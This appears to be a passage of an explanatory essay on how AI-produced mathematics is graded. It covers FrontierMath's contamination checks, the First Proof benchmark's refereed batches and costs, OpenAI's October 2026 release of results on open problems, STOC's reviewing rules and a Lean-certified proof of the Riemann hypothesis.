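OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems of the original set, according to Epoch's conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch kept the right to test models on all of them and publish the results. OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, as counted for version 1, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20.

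A company that has the answers could train its models on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch tests for this by comparing a model's results on the two groups of problems. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems OpenAI can see than on the rest.

| Tier 4 (version 1) | Solved, of 28 that OpenAI can see | Solved, of 20 held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, in either of two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
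| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

The results for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, and after GPT-5.2 Pro's run Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting".

In Tiers 1–3 the difference went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch did not find this statistically significant, but with only 53 solutions held back from OpenAI, a gap would have to be about 15 points to reach significance. The test can therefore rule out wholesale memorisation but would miss a modest advantage. Errors in the answer key weaken it further, because a difference in the share of faulty problems between the two groups could create a gap or hide one.

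OpenAI evaluated its earlier o3 and o3-mini models without Epoch's involvement, using a different selection of 180 problems. Epoch suggested that the different selection, or a more powerful setup with more computing time, might explain why OpenAI's announced results differed from its own.

Secrecy also limited who could audit the benchmark. Anyone can download Humanity's Last Exam, and FutureHouse published its criticism within months of the exam's release. FrontierMath's problems had to stay private so that models could not learn them, so only Epoch and OpenAI could compare a large number of answer keys with the models' answers. The errors stayed in the benchmark for 19 months, and OpenAI, whose access had raised doubts about the benchmark's fairness, noticed how many there were.

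Epoch now audits other makers' benchmarks too. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the launch of its Benchmark Reviews in October. Epoch's own newest mathematics test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, is a set of unsolved problems with no answer key, and Lean checks the proofs.

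## First Proof: thirty specialists grading AI proofs by hand

FrontierMath problems have short answers so that a program can mark them, but First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, requires complete proofs, so somebody has to read every one. It set three batches of ten research problems in 2026. Nobody formally graded the first batch. For the second, in June, and the third, in October, the organisers brought together about thirty specialists for two days to referee the AI systems' work.

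### February: ten problems and no graders

Eleven mathematicians released the first batch of problems on 6 February. Each came from the research of one of the eleven, who had solved it in about five pages but had not yet put the solution online. Most were lemmas from larger works. The group posted encrypted solutions, which it planned to unlock a week later, and invited anyone to try the problems in the meantime.

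Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) said that First Proof was not yet a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and the organisers had not set a grading scheme for the proofs, which only human experts could assess.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published the attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review" for such problems. The organisers had set up a message board for discussing solutions, but Harvard FAS reports that they soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also could not always tell how much of a solution an AI system had produced alone and how much it had produced with a mathematician's guidance. For the next batch, they decided to run the systems themselves and recruit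 referees.

### How the June benchmark worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which took from March to June. The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most 8 pages. Contributors wrote a statement in advance about what was new in their argument, how it worked and how long it had taken them. They agreed not to work for AI companies until after September.

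In late April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, using a service that promised not to keep the queries. Each model had 30 minutes, and none solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose. Two other candidate problems were dropped because the models showed that the results followed quickly from published work.

Like First Proof, Humanity's Last Exam used model failure as a filter, and this let in questions with wrong answer keys. First Proof had more protection against such errors. A specialist refereed each human solution before the test, and some contributors revised theirs as a result. If a false statement had remained, the referees reading the AI solutions would have had a good chance of noticing it, because they were following arguments rather than comparing answers with a key.

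Only systems built on publicly available models could enter because, as Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof*, people need to know that the public could do the same, and at what cost. According to 王 (2026) in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, the rule kept out Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system. Four systems took part, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem with a short prompt. The other three were harnesses, meaning code that calls AI models repeatedly to produce one answer: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The organisers ran each system on a computer they controlled, for at most 24 hours and with no human help. Server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

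Contributors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organisers had three for each problem. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and chose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections
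- minor revisions, for a few errors that an author could readily correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable

The first two counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When some referees asked where to draw it, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the area making the correction. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough not to need to see the result. Wiles's 1993 manuscript would have failed this test, since Katz saw two attempts to answer his question and neither satisfied him.

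The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be graded "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2 followed a published paper almost line by line in places without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the answer at once, but it passed here. A pass therefore meant only that the mathematics was right or nearly right.

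According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### The June results

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
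| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved the problem it missed, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT did alone, at 27 times the cost. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT, at 41 times the cost. Momus used a Gemini model, and its developers say technical faults corrupted part of its run.

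The contributors' advance statements let us compare the systems' success with human effort. Seven of the statements give some idea of the time involved.

| Problem | Time according to the contributors | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2, discrete geometry | about 4 years, off and on, for the original theorem that it adapts | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
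| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 of 4 |

The easiest problem for people was also the easiest for the systems, but otherwise the time people took to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of a theorem that had taken its contributors months, while no system made substantial progress on problem 4. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best when a problem resembled published work. All three successful solutions to problem 2 adapted Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem to the new setting.

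Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told reporters that the unsolved problems seemed further from the existing literature but were not necessarily harder. According to 王, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some problems the systems never found a key idea used in the human solution, and on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details.

### A problem whose full answer nobody knew

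Problem 3, a question about random sums from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, shows an advantage of referees over an answer key. A total weight of 1 is divided among any number of items, and each item is kept independently with probability *p*, so the average weight kept is *p*. The contributors asked for which values of *p* the chance of keeping at least *p* is itself at least *p*, however the weight is divided.

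Three equal items rule out *p* = 0.4. Each weighs one third, so keeping at least 0.4 means keeping two or three of them. The chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. The same division rules out every *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, and other divisions rule out everything from there to 1, apart from 1/2 and 1 themselves.

The contributors suspect that the inequality always holds for *p* up to 1/3, but their proof covers only *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The proof relies on a connection they noticed with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem about sums of numbers that mathematicians have only partly solved. Proving the inequality up to 1/3 may be as hard as proving that conjecture in full.

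The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both gave the whole range up to 1/3 as the answer, which is probably right. Each proof depended on a lemma comparing unequal weights with equal ones, and cited papers that do not contain it. The referees rejected both solutions. They constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the lemma and noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply a form of another open conjecture.

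ProofCouncil claimed less, proving the inequality for *p* = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* ≥ 6. The result for the second family appears to be new. ProofCouncil also gave counterexamples for every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. It missed the connection that the contributors considered their main contribution, but all three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved the inequality only for the first family and wrongly concluded that no other positive values worked, and its proof was rejected.

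If the organisers had used "every *p* up to 1/3, and also 1/2 and 1" as an answer key, a program would have marked the two invalid proofs correct and the valid partial one wrong. The referees' decision was still a matter of judgement, because neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had answered the question as written. A stricter panel could have withheld the pass, leaving ProofCouncil with five, the same as ChatGPT.

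### Where the solutions went wrong

Referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and skipped over the most difficult ones. In problem 9, the UCLA harness justified a step by noting that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was mostly clear, but at the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

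A citation can also hide a missing proof. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, and deduced the required result in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the quoted theorem was essentially the problem itself and that Guth's paper does not contain it.

The error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 was harder to see. The problem is whether a certain equation with random noise can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT's argument needed a certain property, which it called its "key point", to hold from every starting state. The theorem it cited guarantees the property only from almost every starting state, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Those exceptions matter because a second invariant measure could be concentrated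 on them. The editors thought a non-expert would have found the mistake hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem in a new way and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had.

Specialists have an advantage with solutions like these because they usually know which step is hard and can turn to it first. Someone who checked pages at random would mostly see correct algebra. But specialists still have to read a correct solution in full, and the systems' writing often made this slow. One referee called the UCLA proof for problem 6 essentially flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

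The referees' sharpest disagreement was over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8. The solution relied on a statement about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence among vectors, and cited two sources for it as a known fact. One source proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true. They spent a long time looking for a proof, came up with some ideas, and agreed that completing one would take substantial work. They could not agree whether the missing proof called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection. On problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT's solution between major revisions and rejection.

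Neither case affected the number of passes. The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed, which suggests that the line between minor and major revisions was workable. The editors had told the referees to make their own judgements, but the referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if they had worked separately.

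### The cost of reading 39 solutions

Thirty referees working for two days make 60 expert-days. Divided among 39 solutions, that is

60 / 39 ≈ 1.5 expert-days per solution

Each solution had two or three referees, so the referees wrote between 78 and 117 reports. If they worked eight hours a day, each report took about four to six hours. This estimate leaves out the contributors' time, the refereeing of the human solutions and the editors' work, which continued until 8 June.

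At that rate, a referee reading a 12-page solution covered two to three pages an hour, whereas Katz covered about half a page a day of Wiles's manuscript. Wiles's mathematics was much harder, and the Harvard referees could stop reading a solution once they found a fatal error. But they may also have missed some mistakes in the solutions they passed. The organisers published every solution and report, so other specialists can check for missed mistakes.

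Grading the solutions cost far more than producing them. The organisers gave referees only modest research funding, but if a day of an expert's time is worth $1,000, grading all 39 solutions cost about $60,000, compared with $9,116 for the computing. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost less than $12 each to produce and, at that rate, about $1,500 each to grade.

Refereeing is therefore impractical for a large benchmark. At the same rate, grading one system's proofs on a benchmark the size of FrontierMath would take about 520 expert-days, or two working years for one specialist.

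### October: negative marks and nine problems solved

For the third batch, the organisers raised the page limit for human proofs from 8 to 12. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). This removed an ambiguity in "minor revisions", which had covered both small mathematical gaps and serious failures to credit earlier work.

The organisers also introduced negative marks. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, who relay the scores, correctness ran from −1 to 1, a problem left unanswered scored 0, and an average of at least 0.5 from the referees counted as correct. Suppose a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with a probability *q* of being right then expects

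*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

points from submitting, so it should submit only when *q* is above one half.

Testing took place from 2 to 5 October, and thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October.

| System | Developer | Models used | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | academic team | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
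| MerLean | academic team | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Extra computing did not guarantee a better result. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than that model did from a single query.

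Siege was the system that used the option not to answer. It declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved four, but if it submitted all ten and each solution earned either 1 or −1, it would have scored −2 and Siege +1. Declining also saves referees' time. Siege's five abstentions left at most 45 solutions to grade, with at least 1.3 expert-days for each.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. If it answered all ten problems and its solutions took an average amount of time to grade, the grading took about 13 expert-days. Negative marks did not prevent this, because a system can only decline the problems it is likely to fail if it can predict which ones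 they are.

The separate scores showed that correct mathematics was often poorly presented. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Based on the June verdicts, ProofCouncil's total rose by three, so the organisers presumably credited it with the problem it lost to server errors. The two batches differed in their problems, page limit and scoring system, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone.

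### What limits refereeing as a benchmark

Ten problems say little about small differences. A system that solves nine of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, at 95% confidence. Even ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra in October is weak evidence. The scores that Jiang and colleagues discuss imply that the two systems differed on four problems. ProofCouncil alone solved three of them, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved the fourth. If the systems were equally good, a split of three to one or wider would occur in 10 of 16 cases:

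2 × (4 + 1) / 2⁴ = 62.5%

GPT-6 Astra's solution to that fourth problem also averaged only 0.67, so at least one referee gave it less than full marks, and the result could have changed if a single referee had scored it lower.

A batch of 100 problems would give much firmer results, but grading the same five systems on it would take about 300 referees two days. The problems would also have to be new, because the organisers publish each batch with its solutions and cannot use it again. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year.

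Referees are hard to find because few people know each subject well enough, and those who do are often close to the problem. One referee of problem 2 complained in June that the UCLA solution cited two older papers but left out "mine". The missing paper was Schwartz's, so the referee was evidently Schwartz, who contributed the problem. He was probably the best person to recognise the borrowed argument, but he also had a personal interest in how the system credited it. First Proof's funding raises a similar issue because it accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. In June it used such donations for problem writing and refereeing but did not pay its editors from them. Hiding the systems' names protects against favouritism towards a donor.

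The page limit keeps the reading manageable but restricts what the benchmark can test. If refereeing time grows in proportion to length, grading 39 solutions of 50 pages instead of 12 would take about 250 expert-days, or more than eight days for each of thirty referees. The real increase would probably be larger, because a long argument has more parts that depend on each other. In February the organisers described their subject as the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has worked out what the question is. The page limit narrows that further, to research that a specialist can check in an afternoon.

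Within those limits, First Proof was approaching saturation while its problems were still easier than the hardest that referees could grade. Referees reached a verdict on every solution in both graded batches, including several with subtle errors, and by October every problem had been solved by at least one system. In the Kepler case, by contrast, the referees were unable to finish checking the proof.

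The organisers could look for problems with short proofs that are still hard for AI systems. The June results show that human effort doesn't identify these reliably, so the organisers would have to test candidate problems on models first. The June tests left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available on terms that kept the queries private, and it then solved five of the ten problems. Including the strongest models would make the selected problems harder, but scores would also depend on which models were used to select the problems. A fall from nine correct to four might then reflect stricter selection rather than a weaker system.

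First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test frontier and open-weight systems separately, because the gap between them has become so large and the organisers want to find out how open-weight systems fail. Separate tests could also let the organisers give frontier systems harder problems without asking referees to read weaker systems' failed attempts at those problems.

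## OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems, October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. It also stated roughly how many problems its model had tried, so the release can be read as a benchmark score. The score's reliability depends on how well the 372 successes are checked, and most of that checking had still to be done. By comparison, First Proof's thirty reviewers met on 8 October to grade at most 45 AI-written proofs.

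### What OpenAI published

The manuscripts came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September. OpenAI put the papers in a public repository and grouped them into 372 families, one for each problem or cluster of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, with 73 papers between them.

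Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down the claims. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. About a fifth of the results (78) were counterexamples, most of the others were general proofs, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking" per result. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Two results did not follow the standard procedure, and a person edited the write-up of one of them to make it more readable. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

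A week earlier, guidelines from an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had called on AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, but its model was still private and it released more than 97% of the results without their prompts.

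### A score out of 4,000

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate depends on what counts as a success.

| Counted as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Open problems have no answer key, so an undetected error in a solution raises the score, whereas wrong answer keys lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. In First Proof's October batch, referees found that three of the ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, were incorrect. If the 216 or so results without a Lean proof were wrong at the same rate, about 65 would be wrong and the top figure in the table would drop from 9.3% to 7.7%. The actual drop may be smaller, since OpenAI chose which attempts to publish.

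With errors of that size, the model would still appear able to solve a substantial number of open problems, but no one could say whether a rival that scored 8.5% was better or worse.

The choice of problems matters more than the errors. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The fall from 45% to 9% is weak evidence about the model unless the two sets of problems were equally hard. To reproduce the score, another developer would need all 4,000 problems in OpenAI's wording, including the 3,600 or so without a published result. It would also help to know how often the model claimed a proof that OpenAI then rejected, because a system that produces ten convincing wrong proofs for every right one takes far more time to check than one that reports when it has failed.

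### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry on 7 October, less than a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues regard these repairs as normal for research mathematics.

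The 17 corrections amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum for the error rate. Reading everything in those four days at First Proof's pace would have taken about 270 specialists working full time. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". It promised to fix problems quickly and keeps every earlier version public, so outsiders can follow what changes.

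The withdrawals also show that errors in the collection can spread. The model's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem concerns whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It runs to 62 pages and relies on two other new papers from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct would be

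0.95³ ≈ 86%

A checker with limited time should start with the papers that other papers depend on, because an error there can invalidate several results and a successful check raises confidence in all of them.

### Who has checked what

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reported on 9 October that assessing the release would probably take "months if not years". Several kinds of partial check appeared in the first few days.

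| Result | What had happened by about 10 October |
|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | Lean accepted the proof, and an outsider repeated the check |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Lean accepted the proof; a specialist had begun trying to read it |
| A three-dimensional tile that never repeats periodically | a specialist found new ideas in a paper that was needlessly hard to read |
| Several papers on black holes | a specialist found them too vague to check |
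| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | two papers it relies on were unconfirmed |

The 199-page paper on the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much checking a formal proof can save. The paper proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's community library, so there is little room for a mistake about what Lean has checked. In November, the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis made the bound a special case of a stronger theorem.

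Lean users found technical problems in a handful of the other formal statements, though the problems looked easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains that library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts have to read the Lean code to see whether it expresses the theorem in the paper. He said some of the formal versions appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. The 3.9% in the table above is therefore also provisional.

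Specialists could not reach a verdict on some papers that had no Lean version. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because they were too vaguely written. Katz had a similar problem with individual lines of Wiles's manuscript and solved it by e-mailing Wiles, but mathematicians outside OpenAI cannot ask questions of the model that wrote these papers.

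People checking a proof can ask a different model to explain it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. On the night of the release, she sent her first impressions of the model's proof to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posted them on his blog. Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as finding the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one central construction was supposed to guarantee, it pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper. This makes reading faster, but a specialist still has to decide whether the reconstructed argument is the one the paper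 needs.

### About 1,100 expert-days

First Proof's June meeting used about 1.5 expert-days per solution. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would take

722 × 1.5 = 1,083 expert-days

or a little over four working years for one person. First Proof's panel of thirty would need 36 working days. The estimate changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expert-days |
|---|---|
| 1.5 days for every manuscript | 1,083 |
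| 1.5 days for one main paper per problem | 558 |
| Two hours for the 42% with a Lean proof, 1.5 days for the rest | about 700 |
| Manuscripts averaging 36 pages, with time in proportion to length | about 3,250 |

The second row is probably too optimistic, because a problem with several papers often needs all of them. The third row assumes that 42% of the manuscripts have a Lean proof, as Quanta Magazine reports, and that two hours is enough to compare a formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Two hours is more than enough for nine lines about the zeta function, but may be too little for a statement that depends on many new definitions.

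First Proof accepted no solution longer than 12 pages. Reading the 199-page zeta paper would take at least 25 expert-days at First Proof's rate, and more than a year at Katz's pace of half a page a day. Checking OpenAI's results will take even longer if most of them are right, because a referee has to read a correct proof to the end.

Counterexamples are not always quick to check either. Some are a single object that a computer can test in seconds. The three-dimensional tile is also a counterexample, but to confirm it, a checker has to follow a proof that no arrangement of its copies repeats periodically in every direction.

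The costs of producing and checking a result are closer than in First Proof. Leech and colleagues put the computing behind each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. With two manuscripts per problem on average and experts at $1,000 a day, checking a result costs about $2,900. But the model failed on nearly ten problems for each one it solved. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 to produce, so checking may be the smaller expense. The supply of qualified readers is the harder constraint, because a developer can buy more computing within days, while training more specialists in black-hole mathematics takes much longer.

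### Does a proof count if nobody has read it?

The most sustained criticism of the release came from Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists who had made a similar argument in 1979. With Alan Perlis, they had opposed the movement to prove computer programs correct by formal methods, arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise, generalise and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". The social process depends on human attention, and they expect a flood of unread papers to use it up before anyone can separate the good results from the bad.

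The point about attention applies to any result without a Lean proof. One algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to check everything or concede that OpenAI had proved all these conjectures. A benchmark's maker can also leave unchecked results ungraded. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto proposed something similar, which was to treat the papers as "raw data".

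DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing on formal proof. They list specification, regress and utility as the weaknesses of the automated approach. Specification does make grading difficult, as Commelin's remarks about weaker statements show. Regress is the worry that every checker needs its own checker. In practice it can stop fairly early, because Lean applies a small set of fixed rules and outsiders can rerun the check, as one did for the zeta paper. Utility concerns what a proof is good for once it has passed, so it doesn't affect the grade.

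Earlier cases also count against making the social process the only test. Specialists at first accepted Wiles's incomplete proof, and it took a formal proof to settle the Kepler conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton could fairly reply that a reader found Wiles's gap and that people had to formalise the Kepler proof. Even so, a proof can be reliably judged correct before the community has absorbed it.

Aaronson calls 6 October one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. He rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems for mathematicians to enjoy, arguing that anyone may try to solve them and that a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have models this capable. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do new things with them, some of practical use.

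That expectation depends on people reading the papers, and Aaronson writes that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His argument and DeMillo and Lipton's both depend on readers' limited attention, but they disagree about whether the papers deserve it. Aaronson is "pretty sure" about the Unique Games Conjecture because Lean accepted the proof, though no person had yet followed it. That reason doesn't apply to the results without a Lean version, and his argument that they are valuable assumes they are correct.

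The third argument predates the release. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made it on 11 September in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies use famous problems as a benchmark when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

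The declaration questions what the marks measure, not whether they are accurate. Its argument would be just as strong if all 372 results were correct. Understanding is also much harder to grade than correctness. First Proof's separate marks for exposition come closest, but a clear text is only evidence that a reader could understand the result. Finding out whether readers did understand it would require testing them.

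András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with much of the public criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks many statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the purpose of research. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. One of those decisions is which proofs to read, since there are more proofs than readers.

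### How STOC rations its reviewers

Conferences in theoretical computer science already have to make that decision. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's two leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions had already risen by 50% in a year at SODA, which specialises in algorithms, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

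The 99-member programme committee adopted several rules as experiments:

- An author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and all listed authors must be human.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it.

Under STOC's call for papers, authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it with the authors' consent. Publishing the submissions avoids a breach of confidentiality when reviewers give them to a language model.

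OpenAI's manuscripts would be hard to submit under these rules. With a limit of five papers per person, at least 145 people would have to put their names on the manuscripts, and someone would have to explain each one on camera.

Despite the limits, the public list on STOC's website has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and slightly more than the top of the committee's predicted range. A cap on papers per author restrains the most prolific authors but does not limit how many new authors submit. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

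Refereeing 1,665 papers at First Proof's rate would take about 2,500 expert-days. If the committee members shared the work equally, each would spend 25 working days on it in the 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions, compared with 12 days for 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of the work, and conference reviewers do not usually check every line of a proof.

The videos offer a faster way to sort the papers. Watching each one once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly 70 to 105 working days. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and authors may not use them to correct errors or supply missing proofs. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

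A good talk is weak evidence that a proof is correct, as Wiles's 1993 lectures showed. A poor talk is more informative, because if no author can explain the main idea, probably no human has checked the paper, and the reviewers would have to start from nothing. The rule may also exclude some correct results, such as those from authors who are good at proofs and bad at talks, but the committee is trying to save its reviewers' time and has to accept some losses.

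FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is still deciding what to do. After a discussion at its business meeting on 9 November, *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asked researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority in 2027. One of the four options is selecting and refereeing the field's best work. The survey is open until 4 January.

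## Letting a computer check: the Riemann hypothesis and benchmarks of unsolved problems

Lean can check a proof without taking a specialist's time. The biggest test of this so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with no written paper. Alpöge had generated a text version of more than 250,000 pages but thought it unreadable, and he said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. One person would need about 50 working years to read that version at the First Proof referees' pace of two to three pages an hour. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

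### One day of checking

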